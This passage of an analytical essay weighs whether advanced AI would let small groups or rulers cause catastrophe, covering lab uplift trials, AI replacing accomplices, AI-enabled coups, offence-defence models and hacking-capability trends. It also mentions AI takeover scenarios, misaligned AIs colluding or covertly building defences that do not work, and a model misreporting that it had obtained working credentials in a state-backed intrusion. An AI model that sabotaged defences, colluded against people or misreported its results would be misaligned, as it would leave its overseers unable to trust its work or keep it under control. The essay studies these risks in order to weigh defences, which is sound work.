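Choussat argues in *AI and Cheap Weapons* that Aum fell short because it did not understand its weapons, and that technical help would have made them many orders of magnitude more lethal. Bleek gives a reason to be less sure. He thinks several problems could each have made the cult's biological effort fail, so solving one would probably not have been enough.

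Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a group must clear five obstacles to carry out an attack and has a 30% chance at each, so its overall chance of success is 0.24%. Removing one obstacle raises that to 0.81%. An adviser who raises the chance at every obstacle from 30% to 60% raises it to 7.8%, a 32-fold increase. AI could therefore matter a lot if its advice helps at every stage, but fairly little if it helps at only one or two.

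### Does AI supply the missing expertise?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together call on the skills needed to make a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

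Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On one of these, 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

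The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it could have missed a real one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory within eight weeks, but it cannot exclude a useful amount of help.

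The effect is much larger for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the sets also had results for experts with only the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

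Most earlier trials were small. The table combines these two with others listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Year | Participants | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams playing attackers | Planning exercise, with or without AI | No significant difference |
| 2024 | 30 experts | Anthropic trial with three groups | No significant difference |
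| 2025 | 8 people | Anthropic laboratory trial | No evidence of help |
| 2025 | 10 people | Pilot laboratory trial | AI group ahead, but too few people to tell |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | No significant difference |

A controlled trial in the same comparison reported improvements of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, both Anthropic models from 2025. Together, the trials suggest that AI got better at helping people with written work between 2024 and 2026, but that little of this improvement had carried over to hands-on laboratory work by mid-2025.

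One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, presumably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from a description. If tacit knowledge explains the whole gap, more capable chatbots will not help novices much.

The other explanation is that the advice was bad. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so this barrier is already falling, though novices need more than accurate advice to succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often outscored the novices using it, so people were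 not getting the best out of the models even on written tasks.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on attackers' inexperience as a defence at all, since misuse may require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. One task that experts had thought would need a mentor was much easier than they expected. But other tasks were much harder, and about 94% of the participants failed to finish the core sequence.

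Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials and by not requiring anyone to combine the separate tasks. They also made it harder, because a real attacker could work for years, hire colleagues and use newer models. Repeating the study with current models, more time and small teams would provide far better evidence than another written test.

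None of this comes close to testing the AI in Herd's argument, an AGI that gives its holder expert advice on everything. The holder might still lack the manual skill to carry out that advice, but robots could eventually supply that too. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses an early step, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University called AutoDNA in which AI turns written requests into experiments and runs the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could use the laboratory to do anything dangerous.

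### AI in place of accomplices

The staff Turner describes could also expose a plot, since anyone who restocks a laboratory can wonder what it is for. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5% chance of informing on it. A plot of two then stays secret 90% of the time, a plot of twelve 54% of the time, and a plot of a hundred less than 1% of the time. Threats and shared guilt can lower the 5%, as Aum showed, but a plotter who could replace 98 of the hundred people with AI would gain far more secrecy.

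*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), applies this reasoning to people who are already powerful. A leader who wants to seize or keep power by force has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI can do their work, the leader no longer needs their consent. The report stresses three dangers: AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into systems that appear to serve everyone, and a small group with sole access to the most capable AI.

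AI would help a head of state in a different way than it would have helped Aum. A head of state has plenty of experts, money and materials. Often the only obstacle is other people's reluctance, and obedient AI (premise 1) removes that obstacle. AI therefore helps small groups bent on destruction mainly by providing expertise, and would-be rulers mainly by reducing their need for other people's consent. There are fewer would-be rulers, but they start much closer to success.

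An early case of AI doing an accomplice's work came from espionage. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in for a handful of decisions in each operation. The operators had misled Claude about the work's purpose, much as Aum had misled its rank and file.

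The report is Anthropic's own account, and the case has limits as evidence. The hackers were presumably skilled already, so AI saved them labour more than it taught them how to hack. It also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. The group was renting Claude, which allowed Anthropic to notice the activity and close the accounts.

So far, the intent to attack has come from people, and AI has helped with the work. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had ever started a biological weapons project on its own initiative. A person usually still has to do the physical work as well.

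### The barriers that remain

AI helps an attacker least with materials. Choussat argues that even with free and perfect advice, a group seeking nuclear weapons would still face the cost of enrichment and industrial-scale manufacturing. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make. If a nuclear explosion could have been made from glass, metal and a battery, ordinary secrecy and policing would not have been enough. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no group outside a government is believed ever to have had one.

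Other weapons require fewer physical resources. Choussat thinks some non-state groups can afford the remaining physical costs of biological weapons, so the need for expertise was the main protection. Governments can also restrict certain purchases. In 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Cyberattacks require almost no materials besides computers, so almost the only obstacles are the skill required and the defenders' efforts.

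AI might also help a malcontent to earn or steal money, though a group that suddenly grows rich gives the police something to notice.

### The sceptical case

After Aum's attacks, several senior American politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those forecasts roughly 25 years later. Bleek counts just two known attempts by non-state groups to make and spread airborne biological weapons. One was by Aum, a cult that had wealth, time and thousands of members, and faced an inattentive police force. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their efforts.

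On this view, few people want to kill millions, and the traits that lead them to want it also make them bad at it. They quarrel, believe fantasies, flatter their leaders and attract attention. Aum's members, for example, visited an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. The factor *k* would then be well below 1 as long as mass killing takes patience and competence.

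Danzig replied that the world is playing Russian roulette with such groups. Most pursue bizarre and sterile ideas, he argued, but then one turns out to be dangerous. He was struck by how Aum kept returning to biological weapons after each failure. A long period without a mass-casualty attack is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the true chance of an attack were 5% a year, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing none in 25 years.

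The record also comes from a world in which attackers had to be competent themselves. If patient, capable AI does the work, its owner's lack of patience and skill matters much less. The sceptics' best evidence concerns the barrier that AGI would remove, so it supports them while AI remains an unreliable adviser but loses much of its force once AI can do the work reliably.

How much weaker this argument becomes depends on whether there is a dangerous procedure for the AI to find. Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap procedure that would let a small group with ordinary resources do catastrophic damage. None is known today. He thinks people who worry about extinction mostly assume that someone will eventually discover one, while people who dismiss the worry mostly assume that no one will. He suspects that training explains some of the difference, since physicists and chemists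 have a stronger sense than economists of what may still be discovered about matter.

Nielsen also explains why argument rarely settles the question. If a person can describe a recipe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, and people who think they have found one are wisely reluctant to publish it. This is a fair explanation for the missing evidence, but it is not a reason to be more confident that such recipes exist.

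The evidence for scepticism concerns only terrorists, so it is no reason to worry less about governments. Governments have fought wars that killed tens of millions of people, and they had the experts, money and materials to do it without AI.

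## Whether attack or defence has the advantage

A malcontent with obedient AI and a hidden workshop would still have to get past everyone else's defences. Premise 6 is that some attack would get through, and that whoever struck first would probably win. Scholars of war have long debated a similar question, whether the weapons of a given period favour the attacker or the defender.

### A ratio of costs

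The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. The attacker has the advantage if offsetting $1 million of attack takes $3 million of defence, and the defender has it if $300,000 is enough. Political scientists usually measure the reverse, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given defence.

Much of the debate starts from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain that he described the ease of attack in two ways, by how much attackers and defenders each get for their money and by the advantage of moving first. Most later writers kept only the first of these measures.

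Premise 6 combines two ideas, that attack is cheaper than defence and that whoever attacks first wins, and one can be true without the other. A nuclear missile is far cheaper than any reliable defence against it, but a country that fires first does not win if its victim can still fire back.

Critics complain that scholars have no agreed definition of the offence-defence balance and cannot measure it. In reply, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's deployed forces. This definition works tolerably well for land wars between states with known budgets, but it is much less useful for a weapon that nobody has built, because nobody knows what either side would have to pay.

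The balance also differs between kinds of conflict. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, regard AI as neutral in itself, since the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They think attacks are often easier to develop, because an attacker can exploit an existing weakness, while defenders may need many organisations to cooperate and keep adapting. Premise 6 only requires AI to favour attack in one field that matters enough.

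If a small hostile group can spend a thousandth of what the rest of the world spends on defence in a given field, it can win there only if attack is more than a thousand times cheaper than defence. A modest advantage for attackers would worry governments with rivals of similar size, but it would not let a small group defeat them.

A greater advantage for attackers is not always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and their wars are large. A strong advantage makes war likely, but quicker and less destructive. But the attack Herd fears would be both quick and devastating.

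### What happens when both sides do more

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance between attack and defence often changes when both sides double their efforts, although a single ratio implies that it stays the same. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because invaders can walk round it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but makes it far more than twice as effective.

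Their model of hacking works in the same way. A defender's software contains *N* flaws. The attacker makes *A* units of effort and the defender *D*, and each unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of these is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the model gives these results.

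| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for software flaws, attackers benefit at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Defenders benefit later, once there are few flaws they haven't found. AI that searches for flaws increases the effort on both sides, so it could make software less safe for a time and then much safer.

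The model assumes that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders can find them, defenders will never reach the safe end of the table.

If an attacker needs only one flaw, most of the improvement also comes only after the defender has found nearly all of them. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random per unit of effort. If the defender makes 90 units of effort and a small attacker makes 10, the attacker has about a 67% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. The chance falls to 10% only when the defender has found 99.

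Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions. In one version of their model, a border has ten points where an army could cross, and a defending force can stop an attacking force up to twice its size. At most one unit can usefully fight at each point. If each army has two units, the defender puts 0.2 units at every point, the attacker sends one unit to each of two points, and 1.2 units get through. If each army has five units, the defender can put half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can use there, so nobody gets through.

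Higher spending on both sides eventually favours defenders if they can cover every point of attack and if fully covering a point stops attacks there. It can also favour them when some gaps remain, as in the software model if defenders could never find the last few flaws. In missile defence, however, higher spending probably keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they filled the sky. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires two at every missile, 4% of the missiles get through. On average, that is fewer than one missile in an attack of 10, but 40 in an attack of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might be able to cover all the space around a target, though they are far from certain. Unfortunately, they leave attacks with pathogens to future work, although a small group's chances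 matter most in that field.

### Tyre's three questions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, holds that somebody must prevent a hostile superintelligence from existing because nobody could defeat it once it existed. Eli Tyre, whose analysis Herd cites, examined this view and proposed three questions about any means of conflict.

Tyre first asks whether the means of conflict favour attack. Nuclear missiles clearly do, since a country can do little against them except threaten to retaliate.

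He then asks whether it favours the more intelligent side over the better supplied one. He imagines two AI systems fighting with fleets of drones, where one is 1.5 times as intelligent as the other. If the less intelligent AI needs only a few more drones to compensate, supplies matter most. If no realistic number would be enough, intelligence decides the battle.

His last question is how cheaply or quietly someone could develop the means. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because these are hard to make, but they would have almost no hope of enforcing a ban on an equally destructive weapon that cost a few hundred dollars.

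Tyre thinks a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary if conflict between powerful AI systems settles on a means that

(favours attack **or** favours the cleverer side) **and** (is cheap **or** quiet to develop and use).

Nuclear weapons meet the first half of this condition but not the second, so governments can try to ban their spread. If no means of conflict meets both halves, Tyre thinks a large number of reasonably well-aligned AI systems could defend the world against the most powerful one. He adds that the most powerful system must not be too far ahead of the next, and that the systems must not collude. One reader suggested that even in the dangerous case, defenders might be able to wait until a hostile AI had revealed itself, as long as they acted before it had many resources.

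Herd's scenario changes the condition, because Tyre's attacker is a superintelligence cleverer than its opponents, while a malcontent with last year's model is at a disadvantage in any contest that intelligence decides. To meet the first half of the condition, a holder who is behind the leaders therefore needs a means of conflict that favours attack strongly enough to make up for worse AI. The second half also depends on the holder. A government could afford a weapon that was expensive but quiet, while a small group needs a cheap one.

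### The attacker chooses the field

Tyre gives two reasons to expect that some means of conflict will meet his condition. The first is that the attacker chooses the field of conflict, and a sensible attacker will choose one where defenders are weak, even if they are strong almost everywhere else.

If there are 50 independent fields, and defenders have a 99% chance of holding each one, their chance of holding all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 61%. To have a 95% chance of holding them all, they would need about a 99.9% chance of holding each one.

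Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call a similar idea the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in just one field, and winning there is enough to take over, the defence as a whole fails. This is true by definition, so the question is whether such a field exists.

The 61% figure depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. A defender who loses in one field may do so for a reason that applies in many others, such as having worse AI than the attacker. Failures then tend to occur together, which raises the chance of having none at all. The opposite can happen if defenders have a fixed budget and protect one field by neglecting another. The next table keeps the 99% chance in each field and varies only how strongly failures are correlated.

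| How failures in the 50 fields are connected | Chance that all 50 hold |
|---|---|
| They all have one common cause | 99% |
| Half of the risk in each field has a common cause | 77% |
| They are independent | 61% |
| No two ever happen together | 50% |

Even if defence is 99% likely to hold in each field, the chance that it holds in all of them could be anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Failures seem more likely to happen together than separately, because the same AI, police and intelligence services would work on many fields at once. But relying on the same tools in every field also means that defenders risk losing in all of them at once.

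Losing in most fields probably wouldn't decide the outcome, either. German submarines did heavy damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. If only 5 of the 50 fields could lead to a catastrophe, and we still assume the fields are independent, the chance that the defence holds in all 5 is 95%.

The attacker also has to find an undefended field, so a malcontent's chance of success is lower than the 39% chance that at least one exists. Someone who picked a field at random would have only a 1% chance of picking an undefended one. A very capable AI would search much better than that, but some weaknesses are visible only to someone who tries to use them, and a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

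A reader of Tyre's analysis objected that Russia had a great many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. Tyre answered that Russia wanted to take the country, not annihilate its people, which its nuclear weapons could have done. He also suspected that the historical record contains mainly evenly matched conflicts, because one-sided ones end quickly or never start. His first answer works well for malcontents who want destruction, but would-be rulers face much the same difficulties that Russia did.

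Defenders can also put several safeguards in each field. Barten and Martin compare this to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where a hole in one slice is usually covered by the next. If an attack has a 10% chance of getting past each of three safeguards, it has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which can make the defence look stronger than it is. If one mistake disabled all three, the chance would be 10% again.

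### New technology reopens the question

Tyre's second reason is that the balance between attack and defence depends on the technology of the time. In his account, formations of spearmen dominated until mounted knights could defeat them, and knights dominated until longbows and firearms. Advanced AI might bring the next change within months. Even if the first generation of powerful AI happened to favour defenders, the second might not.

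If each generation of technology had a 5% chance of producing a cheap weapon with no good defence, the chance of at least one such weapon in ten generations would be about 40%, and it would approach certainty as the generations continued. If the 5% chance instead halved with each generation, because defenders had closed off more ways to attack, the total would never reach 10%. So Tyre's conclusion that such a weapon is only a matter of time holds if progress keeps opening new ways to attack as fast as defenders close off the old ones.

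Tyre himself points out that attackers' advantages have often been temporary. Escorted convoys made submarines less effective, and ironclad ships reduced the power of naval guns. He speculates that superintelligent opponents might foresee a series of weapons and countermeasures and build only the last ones. The balance would then depend on the limits set by physics, and neither Tyre nor his critics know whether those limits favour attack.

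### The limits on defenders

Defenders may not be free to use everything they have, which a comparison of costs leaves out. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because they would lack resources and people would not trust them enough. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The options he thinks might work are drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or giving the defence of the world to friendly AGIs that people could not correct, and he doubts that anybody would carry them out.

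Barten and Martin write that an attacker's AI can break into computers, steal money and use it to hire people, whereas the owner of a defender's AI would be legally liable for the same acts. They describe five forms a defensive AI could take, each with its own limits.

| Form of defensive AI | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few powers outside those systems |
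| Police | Stop lawbreakers | Can act only after a crime and within its own territory |
| Army | Act abroad | Usually may not act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Discovery could cause a conflict to escalate |
| Sovereign | Whatever the constitution allows | The public may refuse to accept it |

These limits matter more when the attacker is a person. An owner who has lost control of an AI will probably be glad for someone to stop it, but a malcontent will not give permission. Most of the preparations Herd describes, such as buying robots and improving an AI, are legal almost everywhere, so the police might have no grounds to act until very late.

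Changing the law would help, but Barten and Martin warn that rules permissive enough for a powerful defensive AI could themselves endanger citizens or make their lives worse. Public opposition could also grow as the AI became more powerful. In the extreme case, they suggest, the backlash might be so great that a defensive AI could not step even slightly outside the law without taking over the world itself.

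However, lawful defenders can get money, staff and official help that an outlaw can't. Criminals have always been free to ignore the law, and governments have usually survived them because they had far more people and resources. Legal limits seem to hurt defenders most in a field where one early success decides everything, because defenders then have no chance to use their greater resources. These limits constrain governments least, because governments can change their own laws in an emergency.

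Barten and Martin also estimate the present balance in several fields. They think attack has a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in hacking, and that physical defence depends on the circumstances. They call these ratings speculative and did not derive them from measured costs. In a comment on their post, Herd said that defences like theirs would work against AGI but not really against a superintelligence that could invent and plan far better than people. He expected them to provide months or years of safety, which he thought might still be crucial.

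### The case that the balance rarely changes

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technological progress, argued in 2023 that new technology rarely upsets the balance between attack and defence. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year between 1980 and 2020. This was faster than the economy grew, but he says it was in line with the growing share of the economy that was online.

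Tabarrok makes a similar argument about war and disease. Between 1400 and 2013, armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied enormously over that period, but he sees almost no long-run trend. Reading a human genome became about a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

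His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An army that conquers a province then has to defend it, and hackers have to protect their own computers. If new technology makes attack easier and defence harder, each side gains in one role and loses in the other, so the balance of power may hardly change.

Some of Tabarrok's critics think he is measuring the wrong thing. The number of attacks can stay constant while the balance between attack and defence changes greatly, because people adjust what they put at risk. In the Second World War, teams of brilliant people could break the codes of major powers. Today anyone can download encryption that, as far as anyone knows, no government can break. One commenter argued that this was a huge shift towards defence, and that online commerce exists because of it. Without it, people would have kept their valuables off the internet,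 and Tabarrok could still have reported that hackers threatened only a small part of the online economy.

Deaths in war are an even poorer measure. Defenders had the advantage in the trenches of the First World War, yet millions died. Several readers suggested that the death rate mainly reflects how many losses a nation will accept before it gives up. The genome figures are also a weak test. One commenter noted that if something is still too expensive for terrorists, it doesn't matter whether it costs a hundred or a thousand times too much. Sequencing had also been affordable for only about eight years when Tabarrok wrote.

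The most serious objection is that the historical record suffers from selection bias. A collapse of civilisation would have ended the records, so 600 years of good records could not have a collapse in the middle. The absence of a fatal shift is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The death rates in Tabarrok's graph also swing by several orders of magnitude between periods. Even if the balance always returned to normal eventually, that would not help if one of the swings killed everyone first.

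However, selection cannot explain everything, because many disastrous shifts, such as hackers making online banking impossible, would not have ended civilisation and would have left plenty of people to write about them. Tabarrok's evidence is reasonably good that societies adapt to gradual changes they can survive, but it has little bearing on a weapon that would leave them no time to adapt.

His explanation also covers only some malcontents. Someone who wants to rule must hide, survive and then hold on to power, so they must defend as well. A cult that expects to die in its own attack has nothing to defend afterwards.

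### A second AI on the defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more direct case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, the leading AI fills the world with factories and then kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same.

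He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest can surely put air filters, lamps and sensors in buildings. He roughly estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and general improvements to immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. These measures would lower that to about 0.8, so outbreaks would die out.

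Multiplying the three figures assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it would alone. An enemy might also design a disease to evade these measures. Buterin accepts that a biological war between AIs would be extremely dangerous. He thinks a high chance of partial failure would be enough to deter an attack by an AI that was already powerful, because it would have too much to lose. This risk should also discourage would-be rulers, but it would not deter somebody who would be satisfied with killing half of humanity.

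He is even more confident about hacking. If good AI is widely available, programmers can use it to find flaws in their software before they release it, so defenders should win in the long run. He expects flaws to remain where people have not specified clearly what a program should do, and in software where security hardly matters. But if a hundred million superintelligent AIs could not write secure code for critical systems, he argues, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. His argument matches the bottom row of the table on software flaws and has the same weakness, which is that defenders must fix the remaining flaws before attackers use them.

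Buterin sets three conditions for these defences to work. The leading AI must not control the local authorities that run physical security, and it must not be able to hack all their defences at once or persuade everyone that defence is unnecessary. He also believes defence becomes unrealistic when one holder gets far ahead of the rest, so he wants AI capabilities to spread. Herd fears the same spread because it would eventually arm a malcontent.

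Kokotajlo agreed, in comments on his own post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), that a friendly rival could defeat any particular attack if it prepared carefully. But he thought power would be too concentrated by then, and that even a rival only six months behind would probably lose. The stronger AI might think of an attack the rival had missed, or sabotage the rival's defences. Tom Davidson of Forethought disagreed. He thought the rival could easily make up six months, since building factories and taking over the world would take years.

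Several of the other objections concern AI that disobeys. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, noted that the best AI systems in *AI 2027* are all on the same side, so they could secretly produce defences that don't work. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and share the gains. These objections mostly don't apply if premise 1 is true. In Herd's scenario, the second-strongest AI obeys its holder, who has good reason to want working defences. The malcontent may not have the strongest AI either, so Buterin's argument is stronger against Herd's scenario than against the one he was answering.

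Yudkowsky objected that people could often build defences before a disaster but rarely do. He noted that even after Covid-19, governments did not end research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in preventing the next pandemic. An obedient AI will fit air filters in every school only if somebody tells it to and pays for them. Buterin has good reasons to believe that such defences are possible, but much less evidence that anyone will install them in time.

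Buterin would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt down attackers. Kokotajlo agreed that this was better where possible, but noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour. His point applies wherever protecting every possible victim would cost far too much. That might be true of protecting every city from a new kind of weapon, while clean indoor air may be affordable everywhere, because buildings need ventilation anyway and the same equipment works against many diseases.

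The arguments of Tabarrok and Buterin are strongest for a malcontent who wants to rule, because ruling requires winning in many fields and then keeping those gains. Tyre's argument is strongest for someone who wants only destruction, because one cheap attack with no ready defence would be enough. Biology is the most worrying field for such an attack, and also the one where the cost of defence is most uncertain. An attack that would fail against a city with good filters and rapid tests might succeed against one still waiting for them to be delivered.

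## How quickly attack could get ahead of defence

Whether a malcontent's attack gets through depends on when the defence is ready as well as on what it costs. A malcontent who starts behind the leaders succeeds only if

lag + attack time < defence time.

This is the follower's condition in the model of two racing AGIs, where the lag is the first AGI's head start. Attack time and defence time both include planning and carrying out the plan.

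For a malcontent who downloads a finished model, the lag becomes the time from a capability's first appearance at the frontier until the malcontent has it. Defence time starts at the same point and ends when the defence is working wherever people need it.

Taking three months to recognise the danger adds three months to the defenders' defence time, while anticipating it and starting three months early cuts that time by three months.

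### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what hostile users will soon be able to do and can prepare. Heim and Pilz's critical period is much the same.

Toner, who works on AI policy, agrees that AI could make enormously harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she rejects the policy Hendrycks and colleagues favour, which is to keep dangerous models out of hostile hands indefinitely. Any given capability gets cheaper every year, so the controls would have to cover more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. The authorities would eventually have to watch everyone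 with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing openly available equivalents, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities so that defenders can start sooner. If defenders use the extra time, a month gained either way helps them equally.

The buffer could also vanish if, as Toner imagines, someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would get no warning, because attackers would already have the models. She also doubts that societies would cope if several such threats arrived within a few years.

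Her idea fits Choussat's version of the argument better than Herd's. It assumes that a capability appears first in a laboratory where people can study it. If a malcontent's AI secretly invented a new kind of weapon, the defenders might not learn of it until the attack.

### How long a weakness lasts

The time during which an attack would work is

defence time − (lag + attack time),

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, as AISI measured for hacking, and that an attacker needs one month to prepare after downloading the model. The attack is then ready five to eight months after the capability first appears. Software that its owners patch within a month is never vulnerable to it. Equipment that takes 24 months to replace is vulnerable for 16 to 19 months.

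The next table shows what happens when the lag shrinks and the attacker still needs one month.

| Defence time | 7-month lag | 4-month lag | 1-month lag | No lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Never vulnerable | Never | Never | Never, but with no time to spare |
| 6 months | Never | 1 month | 4 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months | 11 months |
| 24 months | 16 months | 19 months | 22 months | 23 months |

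A shorter lag makes the most difference to defences that take about six months. They are ready two months early with a seven-month lag, but five months late with no lag. The slowest equipment is late in every column. The lag would fall to zero if a thief copied a leading model, or its developer published it, on the day it was finished.

Owners rarely replace all their equipment on the last day. If they replace it at a steady rate over 24 months, a third is safe after eight months. The average machine is then vulnerable for about 5.3 months with a seven-month lag, 7.5 months with a four-month lag and 11 months with no lag. Owners who replace the most important third first could protect all of that third before an attack that takes eight months to arrive. But if one old machine is enough to let the attacker into the whole network, the network stays vulnerable until they replace the last old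 machine.

### How fast AI is improving at hacking

Computer security has by far the best measurements. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI models can complete at least 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

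A separate study by Lyptus Research estimates that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study used ten professional security experts and a success rate of 50% rather than 80%, so its agreement on a recent acceleration is fairly good support for that finding.

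The exact rate is uncertain. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 when any one model is left out, but only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure the limit of that model's abilities.

Faster progress gives defenders less warning. Suppose a dangerous kind of attack needs AI that can handle tasks 16 times as long as today's. Reaching that length takes four doublings, or 32 months at the older rate and just under 19 months at the newer one. A government with a two-year plan to prepare would finish in time at the older rate but not at the newer one.

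When progress is faster, the same lag also gives defenders with the newest models a larger lead. Over seven months, the length of task that leading models can handle grows 1.8-fold at the older rate and 2.8-fold at the newer one. Only defenders who are using the better model benefit from this.

### The Zero Energy test

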